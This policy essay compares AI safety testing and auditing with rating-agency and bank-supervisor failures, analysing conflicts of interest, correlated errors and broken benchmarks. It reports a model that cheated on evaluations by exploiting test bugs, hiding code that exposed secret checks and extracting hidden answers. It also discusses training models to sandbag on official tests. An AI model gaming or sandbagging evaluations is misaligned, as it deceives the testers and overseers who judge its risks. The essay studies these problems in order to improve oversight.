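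Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The supervisors were lenient partly because they gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. A state supervisor may reasonably worry that a harsh grade will make a bank lend less to local businesses. If the same is true of AI testers, CAISI's mandate to support American innovation and its small budget may be more serious problems than its staff's previous employers. This is only an analogy, though, because CAISI does not alternate with a second examiner whose results could reveal similar leniency.

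A public body can also be funded in a way that resembles issuer-pays. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a federal agency that supervised savings banks, known as thrifts, and was funded by fees from them. A thrift that disliked its supervision could convert to another type of bank and get a different regulator, and OTS would lose its fees. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, switched from the Comptroller of the Currency to OTS in March 2007.

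The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, provided about 12% to 15% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, according to the Senate investigators' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, but the agency did not force the bank to improve its lending. In an email, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". OTS also obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured the bank's deposits and wanted to examine it more closely. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished OTS.

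Fees were probably not the only reason OTS failed to act, because many regulators underestimated the housing slump. But its examiners had found the problems, and their superiors did little about them. A public tester with competent, honest staff can therefore still fail if its leaders have reasons to avoid confrontation.

OTS depended on fees from firms that could leave for another regulator. CAISI charges developers nothing, but they can still withdraw from its testing. If Congress funded CAISI through fees, it could avoid repeating the OTS arrangement by making both the fees and the testing compulsory.

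### The auditors that developers hire

Private auditing of AI companies has the same basic conflict as issuer-pays credit ratings. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor is to assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors is to receive the reports.

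The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. CNA reported that after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

The Accord is voluntary, and the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. A developer can therefore choose its auditor, pay it and help write the standard the auditor applies. The auditor's task is also narrow, because controls can work exactly as the company designed them and still miss a danger nobody thought to look for.

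There are only six clients, and they will need repeated audits, much as a handful of banks kept bringing new CDOs to the rating agencies. If a specialist firm earned $2 million a year from each of the six and nothing from anyone else, each would provide 16.7% of its income. Auditors in some other fields consider their independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their firm's fees. To bring each of the six down to 10%, the firm would need another $8 million a year from other clients.

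Brundage and colleagues discussed such a limit but thought AI might need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. The history of OTS is a reason for caution. Washington Mutual provided no more than about 15% of OTS's revenue, so even the existing limits might not have revealed the problem.

Their other remedies include standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and an official body that inspects the auditors. The United States created such a body for company accounts after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. They also said an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but they did not think this was enough, since a firm paid a fixed fee this year may still want next year's contract. In an appendix on "auditee pays" models, they warned that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess could end up approving whatever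 they see. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but the Accord's auditors are due to start under the auditee-pays model.

The conflict will matter more if a favourable audit also brings legal benefits. A 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot programme for up to five private verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, criticised such plans because developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers.

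Supporters of independent verification reply that private experts understand the technology better than legislators and can update their methods faster. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a plan in which the government would set safety outcomes and license competing organisations to check whether companies meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, expects companies to volunteer in return for public trust and "legal clarity". Licensing could exclude incompetent verifiers, but competition among the rest could still lower standards, as it seems to have done when Fitch challenged Moody's and S&P. To prevent this, the government would have to check verifiers' work regularly and withdraw licences from lenient firms.

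### A field experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence that a different payment system can make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have their emissions audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment at 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system.

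For the other plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, although repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the difference did not come from a few unusually honest firms.

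The plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Better information therefore changed what the plants did, though much less than it changed what the auditors reported.

This is stronger evidence than the historical comparisons of rating agencies, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But it can't show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random might have achieved much less if the auditors had not expected someone to check their readings.

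It is also uncertain how well the Gujarat results would carry over to AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again with the same instrument, but no comparable instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. A second AI auditor could repeat the first one's test and confirm the score, but the test itself might be poor. The Gujarat auditors could measure pollution and mostly had to stop misreporting it, whereas even an honest AI auditor may not know how dangerous a model is.

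Random assignment is also easier with hundreds of plants than with six companies. An auditor drawn at random might lack the right expertise, have worked for the developer recently or hold shares in it. In Gujarat the law required the audits and the regulator could punish a plant for polluting, but a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the Accord. The experiment therefore supports paying auditors centrally most strongly where audits are compulsory and someone can check the auditor's work.

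### Other ways to pay for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues listed several other sources of money but recommended none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table compares the main ones.

| Who pays the auditor | How this could reduce bias | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer | It loses money if it underestimates a risk that it covers | It has little reason to care about losses above the limit of the policy |
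| A fund that the regulator runs | The developer can't reward a lenient auditor | Political pressure could influence the choice of auditor |
| Business customers | They want to know whether a model is reliable | They may care less about harm to strangers |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | The developers might control it together |

In the essay it republished, the Institute for Law and AI favors making developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Suppose an insurer covers a model for up to $100 million and thinks there is a 1% chance it will have to pay the full amount. An annual premium of $1 million would just cover the expected loss. If the real chance is 5%, the insurer will lose an average of $4 million a year. An auditor that made the same mistake while working for a developer would keep its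 fee and might get more work.

But an insurer that covers $100 million of a $10 billion disaster pays only 1% of the damage, so it has little reason to investigate what could cause the other 99%. Having money at stake also gives insurers a reason to be accurate but not the knowledge they need to be, and they still make mistakes, as AIG did with CDOs.

Insurers may also be unable to get the information they need. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It said that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Compulsory insurance for a few developers might work better, because an insurer could refuse cover unless it got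 access. If every insurer refused, though, the government would have to choose between stopping the developer and waiving the requirement.

Some advocates of insurance and auditing also have an interest in the outcome. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Its funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* has two authors who work for the AI Underwriting Company, which deals in AI insurance. These advocates want auditors to disclose ties of this kind, though the ties don't make the advocates' arguments wrong.

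### The case for public examiners

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American systems for auditing risky products and companies, including aircraft, medical software and public companies' accounts. Government bodies did more of the work themselves when the possible harm to outsiders was severe and uncertain, when the information was sensitive, and when it was expensive to verify what companies said. They help to design aircraft audits, collect the evidence and judge it. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, and government bodies only oversee the auditors.

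Frontier AI resembles aircraft more than radios on these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine companies' governance and security or test models from the outside.

However, they did not measure whether public audits were more accurate. They assumed that an audit system works well when the auditor suits the type of risk. The bank supervisors' record shows that public examiners can be lenient too. Their recommendation is most convincing for tests that involve military secrets or information about biological weapons, which a government may be unable to share with a private firm.

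A public system on this scale would also need far more staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, and proposed paying them with public money and industry fees. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million, five times CAISI's budget. A compulsory levy would not give developers the power that thrifts had over OTS, as long as no developer could avoid paying by choosing another examiner.

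## Is one shared AI test more dangerous than several separate ones?

One shared test is riskier than several separate ones if serious harm requires many dangerous models to get through at once, but safer if one dangerous model is enough. In 2008, similar errors at three rating agencies were riskier than unrelated errors would have been, because the harm came from many bad ratings at once.

Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and any test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the developers use five separate tests that err independently, the chance that all five models are caught is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At least one developer wrongly releases a model the other 41% of the time, and all five do so 0.1⁵ of the time, or 0.001%. If they use one fully shared test, a flaw that hides the danger in one model hides it in all of them, so the developers release all five models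 10% of the time and none the other 90%.

| Dangerous releases needed to cause the harm | Chance with separate tests | Chance with one shared test |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 10% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.86% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

Under both arrangements, the developers wrongly release an average of 0.5 models. If each of these models did the same damage regardless of the others, sharing a test would make no difference to the total damage in the long run. Sharing matters when five such models together do much more than five times the damage of one, or when the first does most of the damage by itself.

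Simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones for hospitals that use AI models to check prescriptions. A hospital that discovers a hidden flaw in one of five models can switch to another, unless all five have the same flaw. But a small group trying to make a biological weapon needs only one model that could help it, so releasing that model is dangerous even if the other four developers withhold theirs.

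The shared test has an advantage only when a single release can cause the harm, although the difference is small when the harm needs two. A single release can be enough for harm from biological or chemical weapons, two of CAISI's main subjects, so for these the comparison with 2008 wrongly suggests that a shared test is more dangerous.

The danger depends more on what the testers have in common than on how many there are. Five agencies that ask the same questions may all make the same mistake, whereas a single agency's mistakes may be unrelated if it examines each model with a different method.

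### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, it takes only one person's misjudgment for the harm to happen. When each person has a probability p of misjudging the action, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

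In one of the paper's examples, the action is moderately harmful and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve. One person acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time, but in a group of four the chance that somebody does is about 50%, even though nobody in the group is selfish or biased towards acting. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and one person doing so was enough to start a plague. The calculation leaves out competition for customers, which gives AI developers another reason to release a model.

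Bostrom and colleagues suggested several ways to counter the curse. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each can demand a wider margin of safety, because someone who alone favours an action has probably overestimated its value. The group can also let one person decide, such as the tallest, a deliberately arbitrary example. In their model of a five-person group, letting the tallest decide worked nearly as well as the best safety margin, and a majority vote worked better than either. However, letting the tallest decide left the group with no protection if that person judged badly.

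If a single government tester had the final word, one organization's judgment would decide whether each model passed. The success of voting suggests having several testers examine every model and combining their results into one decision. The next table shows what happens to one model when five independent testers examine it, if each tester wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

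| Rule for release | A dangerous model gets through | A safe model is held back |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 10% | 10% |
| The developer needs a pass from any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| The developer needs a majority | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| The developer needs all five | 0.001% | 41% |

The same five testers can be much better or much worse than one, depending on the rule. The last row shows the curse in reverse, where every tester has a veto and a single false alarm can stop a useful model. Bostrom and colleagues compared such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others support.

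*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argued that people who acted without general consent have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that history does not clearly support conformity. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. But they suspected that people remember the successes of those who act alone better than the failures.

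In AI testing, Ellsberg's case seems closer to a lone tester who publishes a warning than to a lone developer who releases a model. A mistaken warning delays a developer and costs it money, but further tests can correct it, whereas a mistaken release may be irreversible, especially if anyone can download the model. So it is reasonable to want many people who can raise an alarm and few who can release a model alone.

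A national tester also cannot remove the unilateralist's curse worldwide. Bostrom and colleagues noted that when every country follows its own law, the country that judges an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Even if CAISI judged every American model correctly, a developer in another country could release a dangerous one.

### When separate testers make the same mistakes

The calculations so far treat separate testers as independent, which they rarely are. They often use the same public benchmarks, follow the same published methods and recruit from the same small group of experts.

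Suppose the five testers in the first example use the same method and reach the same verdict a quarter of the time, and err independently otherwise. The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through falls from 41% to 33%, but the chance that all five dangerous models get through rises from 0.001% to 2.5%. Occasional sharing therefore does little to prevent a single bad release but removes most of the protection against the testers all failing together, much as a modest default correlation did in CDOs. Five such testers are still only a quarter as likely as one shared test to clear all the dangerous models.

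Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same method or data and so make the same mistakes. The term comes from the farming of a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. They modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking.

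Suppose the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak applicant second. If both firms use it, one hires the top applicant and the other gets the weak one. With its own ranking, the second firm might well have chosen someone better. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgment and that each firm would rationally adopt, even though the two firms together would hire better people without it. The algorithm's small advantage in accuracy doesn't make up for the loss of a second, independent ranking.

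The result does not apply directly to safety tests, because two firms can't hire the same person but two testers can examine the same model. Even for hiring, the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The incentive, however, does carry over to AI testing. A government with a weaker testing body could sensibly adopt CAISI's more accurate verdict. If other governments did the same, hardly anyone would be left to notice CAISI's mistakes.

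AI models are another source of shared error, because testers often use one model to grade another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When more accurate models were wrong, they agreed more often, even if different companies had made them. A model used as a grader also gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

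Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong, which would look like a shared error. Kim and colleagues also studied models that are now old. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, with models that got a legal question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

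That study also shows that voting does not reliably correct shared errors. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes, which probably explains part of the gap. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A panel of AI testers could make better use of what individual members find than a simple vote does, by investigating any alarm that only one tester raises.

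### When the government's test replaces the developer's

Adding a government test to a developer's own test has a very different effect from replacing the developer's test. Suppose the developer's test misses 20% of dangerous models and the government's misses 10%. If the government's test replaces the developer's, 10 of every 100 dangerous models get through. If both tests are used, they err independently, and a warning from either one stops the release, then the government's test catches 18 of the 20 models the developer's test misses, and only two get through.

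If the developer stops running its own test because the government's is twice as accurate, ten dangerous models get through instead of two. The developer's test was worth having because it caught eight of the ten that the government's test missed.

The protection lost by dropping the developer's test depends on how many of the dangers missed by the government's test it also misses. If the government's test misses 10% of dangers and the developer's test misses a fifth of those, the two together miss 2%. If the developer's test misses half of them, the two together miss 5%, and dropping the developer's test doubles that to 10%. If it misses all of them, dropping it loses no protection. A test that uses unusual methods can therefore be worth keeping even if it is not very accurate, because it may catch dangers that the other test misses.

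A developer could also keep its test but spend less on it. If the test's miss rate rose from 20% to 60%, the two independent tests together would miss 6% of dangers, three times as many as before. CAISI's agreements do not encourage this, but testing costs money and delays a launch, and a manager who expects the government to test the model anyway may struggle to justify the full expense. Requiring developers to test their models themselves, as national banks must analyse bonds for themselves, would reduce this risk.

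### Flaws in tests that everyone used

The most widely used AI tests have had large errors that affected every model at once. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

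*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that all the models' scores rose after the corrections but their ranking was largely unchanged. Comparing the models with one another would hardly have revealed the flaw, because it made all of them look weaker than they were.

Errors that lower a model's score are dangerous in a safety test because they can hide what the model is able to do. Suppose a government flags any model that answers at least 50 of 100 questions about weapons correctly, but the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. A model that can answer 60% of such questions will score about 42 and avoid the flag. If five governments use the same test, all five will clear the model. FrontierMath tests mathematics, so its errors did not have this effect, but people who write questions about weapons can also get answers wrong.

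OpenAI had a similar experience with a programming test. In 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, after three experts had reviewed each one. In February 2026 it examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those. In one task, the automatic check required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers use another test, SWE-Bench Pro.

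In July OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. An automated review with human supervision had found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and experienced engineers had found 249. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. They could do so because some checks were weak enough to accept an incomplete solution.

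OpenAI uses test results to help decide whether to release its models, including under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. If other developers had followed OpenAI's advice and used the same test, they would have relied on the same broken tasks.

Separate assessors did notice problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after it found models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set. The auditor judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply.

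However, these tests also received scrutiny because so many people used them. If five developers had each used a private test with the same proportion of errors, nobody might have publicly audited any of the tests. A mistake in a shared test can put everyone at risk, but the test's wide use also makes the mistake worth the effort of finding and correcting.

Even a careful tester may not reach a single answer from one set of data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden methods (METR, 2026).

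| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure. If it had published only the first, as its usual rule suggested, readers would not have known how much depended on that rule. An official tester whose result had legal force would have to choose one figure, and that choice could decide whether the model crossed a threshold.

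METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had provided. That was a reasonable way to deal with an unclear result, but it made METR's judgment depend partly on OpenAI's own measurements, so the two separate organisations could make the same errors.

### Building models to fit the test

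A developer that knows which test its model must pass can prepare the model for that test, as banks did when they designed CDOs using the agencies' rating models. This can happen without intent to deceive. The tasks in the coding test SWE-bench Verified came from public software projects, which many developers use to train their models. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the instructions alone. In one case, its written reasoning included a requirement that was missing from the instructions but that it had learned from the software's release notes.

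Models can also defeat a test while taking it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide code in its early submissions that revealed a task's secret checks. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. These methods raised its score, but most developers would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer could train its model to fail questions that resemble the official ones without removing the underlying ability. A shared test would then give the same false reassurance about every model trained this way.

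Repeated attempts weaken a test even if its contents stay secret. Suppose a developer changes a dangerous model slightly after each failure without removing the danger, and each new version has an independent 10% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 41%, the same as if the developer had submitted one model to five independent testers with that error rate and used the most favorable result. A tester can reduce this risk by counting the attempts and investigating what changed between them.

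Secret questions are harder to prepare for, which is one advantage of the NSA's classified benchmark. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Anyone could audit the public tasks in the SWE-bench tests, while Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch itself found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The secrecy was also uneven, since OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

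Several secret tests would be better protected than one, because a developer that learned the contents of one would still have to pass the others. Brundage and colleagues recommended that auditors choose their own measures and criteria rather than only check the ones a company has selected. If they did, their tests would probably differ more than they do now.

### What several testers would cost

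Good testers are scarce, so five testing bodies would probably each be weaker than a single large one. Stein and colleagues estimated that examining a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. At that rate, one body would need 36 people to cover biology, chemistry and hacking, and five bodies would need 180. If only 36 suitable people exist, each of the five bodies would get about seven.

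Suppose that dividing one body's staff among five independent testers raises the false-pass rate from 10% for the single body to 20% for each tester. A majority of the five would then wrongly clear a dangerous model 5.8% of the time, which is better than the single body's 10%. If each tester's rate rises to 30%, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, and the single body is better. Any overlap in the testers' errors further weakens the case for dividing the staff.

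Access is a second limit, because developers may be willing to show an unreleased model to one trusted body but not to five. Each extra tester creates another chance of a leak, and tests for weapons capabilities can also involve classified information. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's report before publication. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. More testers on such terms would add expertise but not much independence.

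A third danger is that developers will shop for a lenient tester, as banks did with rating agencies. If a developer can take a dangerous model to five independent testers and publish only the best result, it gets a false pass 41% of the time, even if no tester is lenient. The standard contracts that Brundage and colleagues proposed are meant to prevent this. Rules could also require developers to announce each test before it begins and report every result. Each new finding would then add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them.

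The gain from each extra tester also falls quickly. If one tester gives a false pass 10% of the time, and two independent testers must both clear a model, dangerous models get through 1% of the time. But if the two testers share a method that makes them reach the same verdict a quarter of the time, dangerous models get through 3.25% of the time. A third tester that shares the method lowers this only to about 2.6%, and adding more can't bring it below 2.5%. So it would usually be better to pay for a second tester with different questions, methods and staff than for several more that work like the first. The UK AI Security Institute could be that second tester for American models, but only if it does not rely on CAISI's benchmarks.

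## Would anyone notice if the AI test were wrong?

At least a year before Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades in July 2007, people inside and outside the rating agencies noticed that mortgage ratings were too generous, but few of their warnings changed a rating. If a government tester wrongly cleared an AI model, there would probably be fewer warnings, because dangerous failures are rare, nobody trades on the result, and the American government keeps much of its testing secret.

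### The warnings before July 2007

The table dates some of the main warnings. Most come from the internal documents and testimony in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

| Date | Warning | Months before the mass downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Moody's began publishing warnings about mortgage risks, according to its chief executive | 48 |
| May 2005 | The fund manager Michael Burry began buying credit default swaps on subprime securities | 26 |
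| September 2005 | S&P published *Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?*, about the losers from a housing slump | 22 |
| July 2006 | S&P decided that new subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses | 12 |
| September 2006 | S&P employees discussed losses of about 50% at the level of individual loans | 10 |
| February 2007 | Market prices of BBB subprime securities fell steeply | 5 |
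| February 2007 | A colleague told S&P's head of mortgage surveillance that the ratings would not hold through the year | 5 |

The agencies publicly issued some of these warnings themselves while they kept awarding triple-A ratings. Investors who read S&P's research got a different message than those who looked only at its ratings, and the rules for banks and funds referred only to the ratings.

The agencies also published default rates for each grade, the closest thing they had to a track record. These rates gave almost no warning, because most subprime securities from 2005 and 2006 were too new to have a record. On September 13, 2005, S&P published a simulation of a housing slump in which only the lowest-rated mortgage securities defaulted. The prediction was clear, but nobody could check it until house prices fell.

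A long record can also hide a change in standards. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) found that the agencies gave high ratings to a smaller share of riskier mortgage deals, so the ratings contained useful information. But the standards behind the ratings varied over time, so the performance of triple-A securities from 2001 was a poor guide to those from 2006. When Vickie Tillman, S&P's head of ratings, testified to the Senate in September 2007, 11 weeks after the mass downgrades began, she still wanted to explain the agency's rigor and overall record (Tillman, 2007, *Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman*).

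Market prices reacted sooner. From January 2006, traders could follow the ABX indices, each based on credit default swaps on 20 subprime securities with the same grade. The BBB index fell steeply in February 2007, which showed that traders expected heavy losses. But the triple-A index stayed close to face value until July, so holders of triple-A securities got little warning from it.

In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), Manuel Adelino tested whether investors foresaw losses when they first bought mortgage securities. For securities rated below triple-A, a higher initial yield predicted worse performance, even among securities with the same rating, so buyers evidently knew something the ratings left out. Initial yields on triple-A securities did not predict performance, so their buyers had apparently done little to tell good securities from bad.

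Echeverry (2017) also used market prices, but to estimate how strongly investors expected mortgages to default together. These estimates helped predict downgrades, but how well depended on how thoroughly lenders had documented borrowers' finances. He blamed the errors on investors in poorly documented loans rather than on triple-A investors in general. The two studies differ on who was least informed, but both suggest that prices carried some information the ratings lacked. A regulator could not have relied on that information for triple-A securities, which mattered most to banks and money market funds.

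Short sellers had the strongest reason to find mistakes, since they made money if the securities failed. In a stock market, short sellers sell shares, which tends to lower the price and warn others. To bet against subprime securities, they had to buy credit default swaps, which many CDOs could sell because their investors trusted the ratings. The premiums that short sellers paid therefore helped to fund more CDOs. The hedge fund Paulson & Co. bet against Abacus 2007-AC1, the CDO that consisted entirely of swaps. Goldman Sachs, which arranged it, did not tell investors that Paulson had helped to choose the securities.

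### Why the agencies did not re-rate old securities

The agencies' best chance to correct their ratings came in 2006, when they improved their models. S&P's new model required 40% more protection against losses for subprime securities, and Moody's raised its requirement by about 30%. Suppose a $100 million pool had needed a $20 million cushion beneath its triple-A tranche. A 40% increase would raise the cushion to $28 million, so $8 million of the securities already rated triple-A would no longer qualify.

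Both agencies applied the new models only to new securities. They told Senate investigators that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide to existing pools than a model. This is reasonable for old loans, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and their payment records did not yet show what would happen when borrowers could no longer refinance.

Internal emails show that S&P staff had other reasons for not retesting existing deals. In June 2005 the head of the CDO group wrote that S&P lacked the capacity to retest every deal and that some colleagues doubted it would be responsible to do so. In October a manager listed a shortage of staff, a lack of suitable models for old deals, and the market disruption that widespread rating changes could cause. Several S&P managers and analysts later confirmed to the investigators that these were the real reasons. Former employees also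 testified that managers had refused to reappraise existing deals for fear of losing market share, as Risk.net reported in *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*.

The agencies had surveillance teams to monitor old ratings, and issuers paid yearly fees for this. In 2007 Moody's had about 26 people monitoring more than 13,000 CDO securities, or about 500 each. A reader of a draft Moody's article suggested leaving out the staff count because critics might use it. At S&P, nearly half of the mortgage surveillance staff also helped to rate new deals.

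S&P's surveillance staff also had limited freedom to act. An executive wrote in July 2007 that they could downgrade a security only after it had suffered actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time. The highest junk rating is ten notches below triple-A, so at that pace a triple-A security that clearly deserved a junk rating would have needed four downgrades.

Employees who pressed for change risked their careers. Peter D'Erchia, S&P's global head of structured finance surveillance, told investigators that in late 2006 he had urged his superiors to downgrade many more subprime securities. His manager disagreed and later gave him a disappointing evaluation, which D'Erchia attributed to that disagreement. He lost the post in 2008, although S&P called this part of a staff reduction and rehired him elsewhere.

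Even a specific error could go uncorrected for some time after someone reported it. In March 2006 an investment manager at Aladdin Capital told S&P that its CDO model had an assumption backwards. The model assumed a correlation of 5% between two companies in the same region but different industries, and none between two in the same region and industry. S&P's staff already knew about the mistake and had decided to correct it at the next update.

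The emails are easier to interpret now than they were at the time, and investigators selected those that mattered most. Some official warnings also underestimated the central danger. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation warned about risky borrowers but thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely. The agencies were already downgrading mortgage securities before July 2007. S&P downgraded 739 in the first half of that year and Moody's about 480, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. But S&P downgraded more than 1,000 in July alone.

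Outside pressure came too late to help, because most of the securities had already been sold on the strength of their old ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that the SEC began its first examinations of the major agencies only in the summer of 2007, after the mass downgrades had started. Shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009.

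### Why mistakes in AI tests may be harder to see

A tester that clears an AI model as unable to help with a biological weapon gets no regular evidence of whether it was right, whereas a mortgage lender learns every month whether its borrowers have paid. If nobody makes a weapon, the model may be harmless, or nobody capable of misusing it may have tried.

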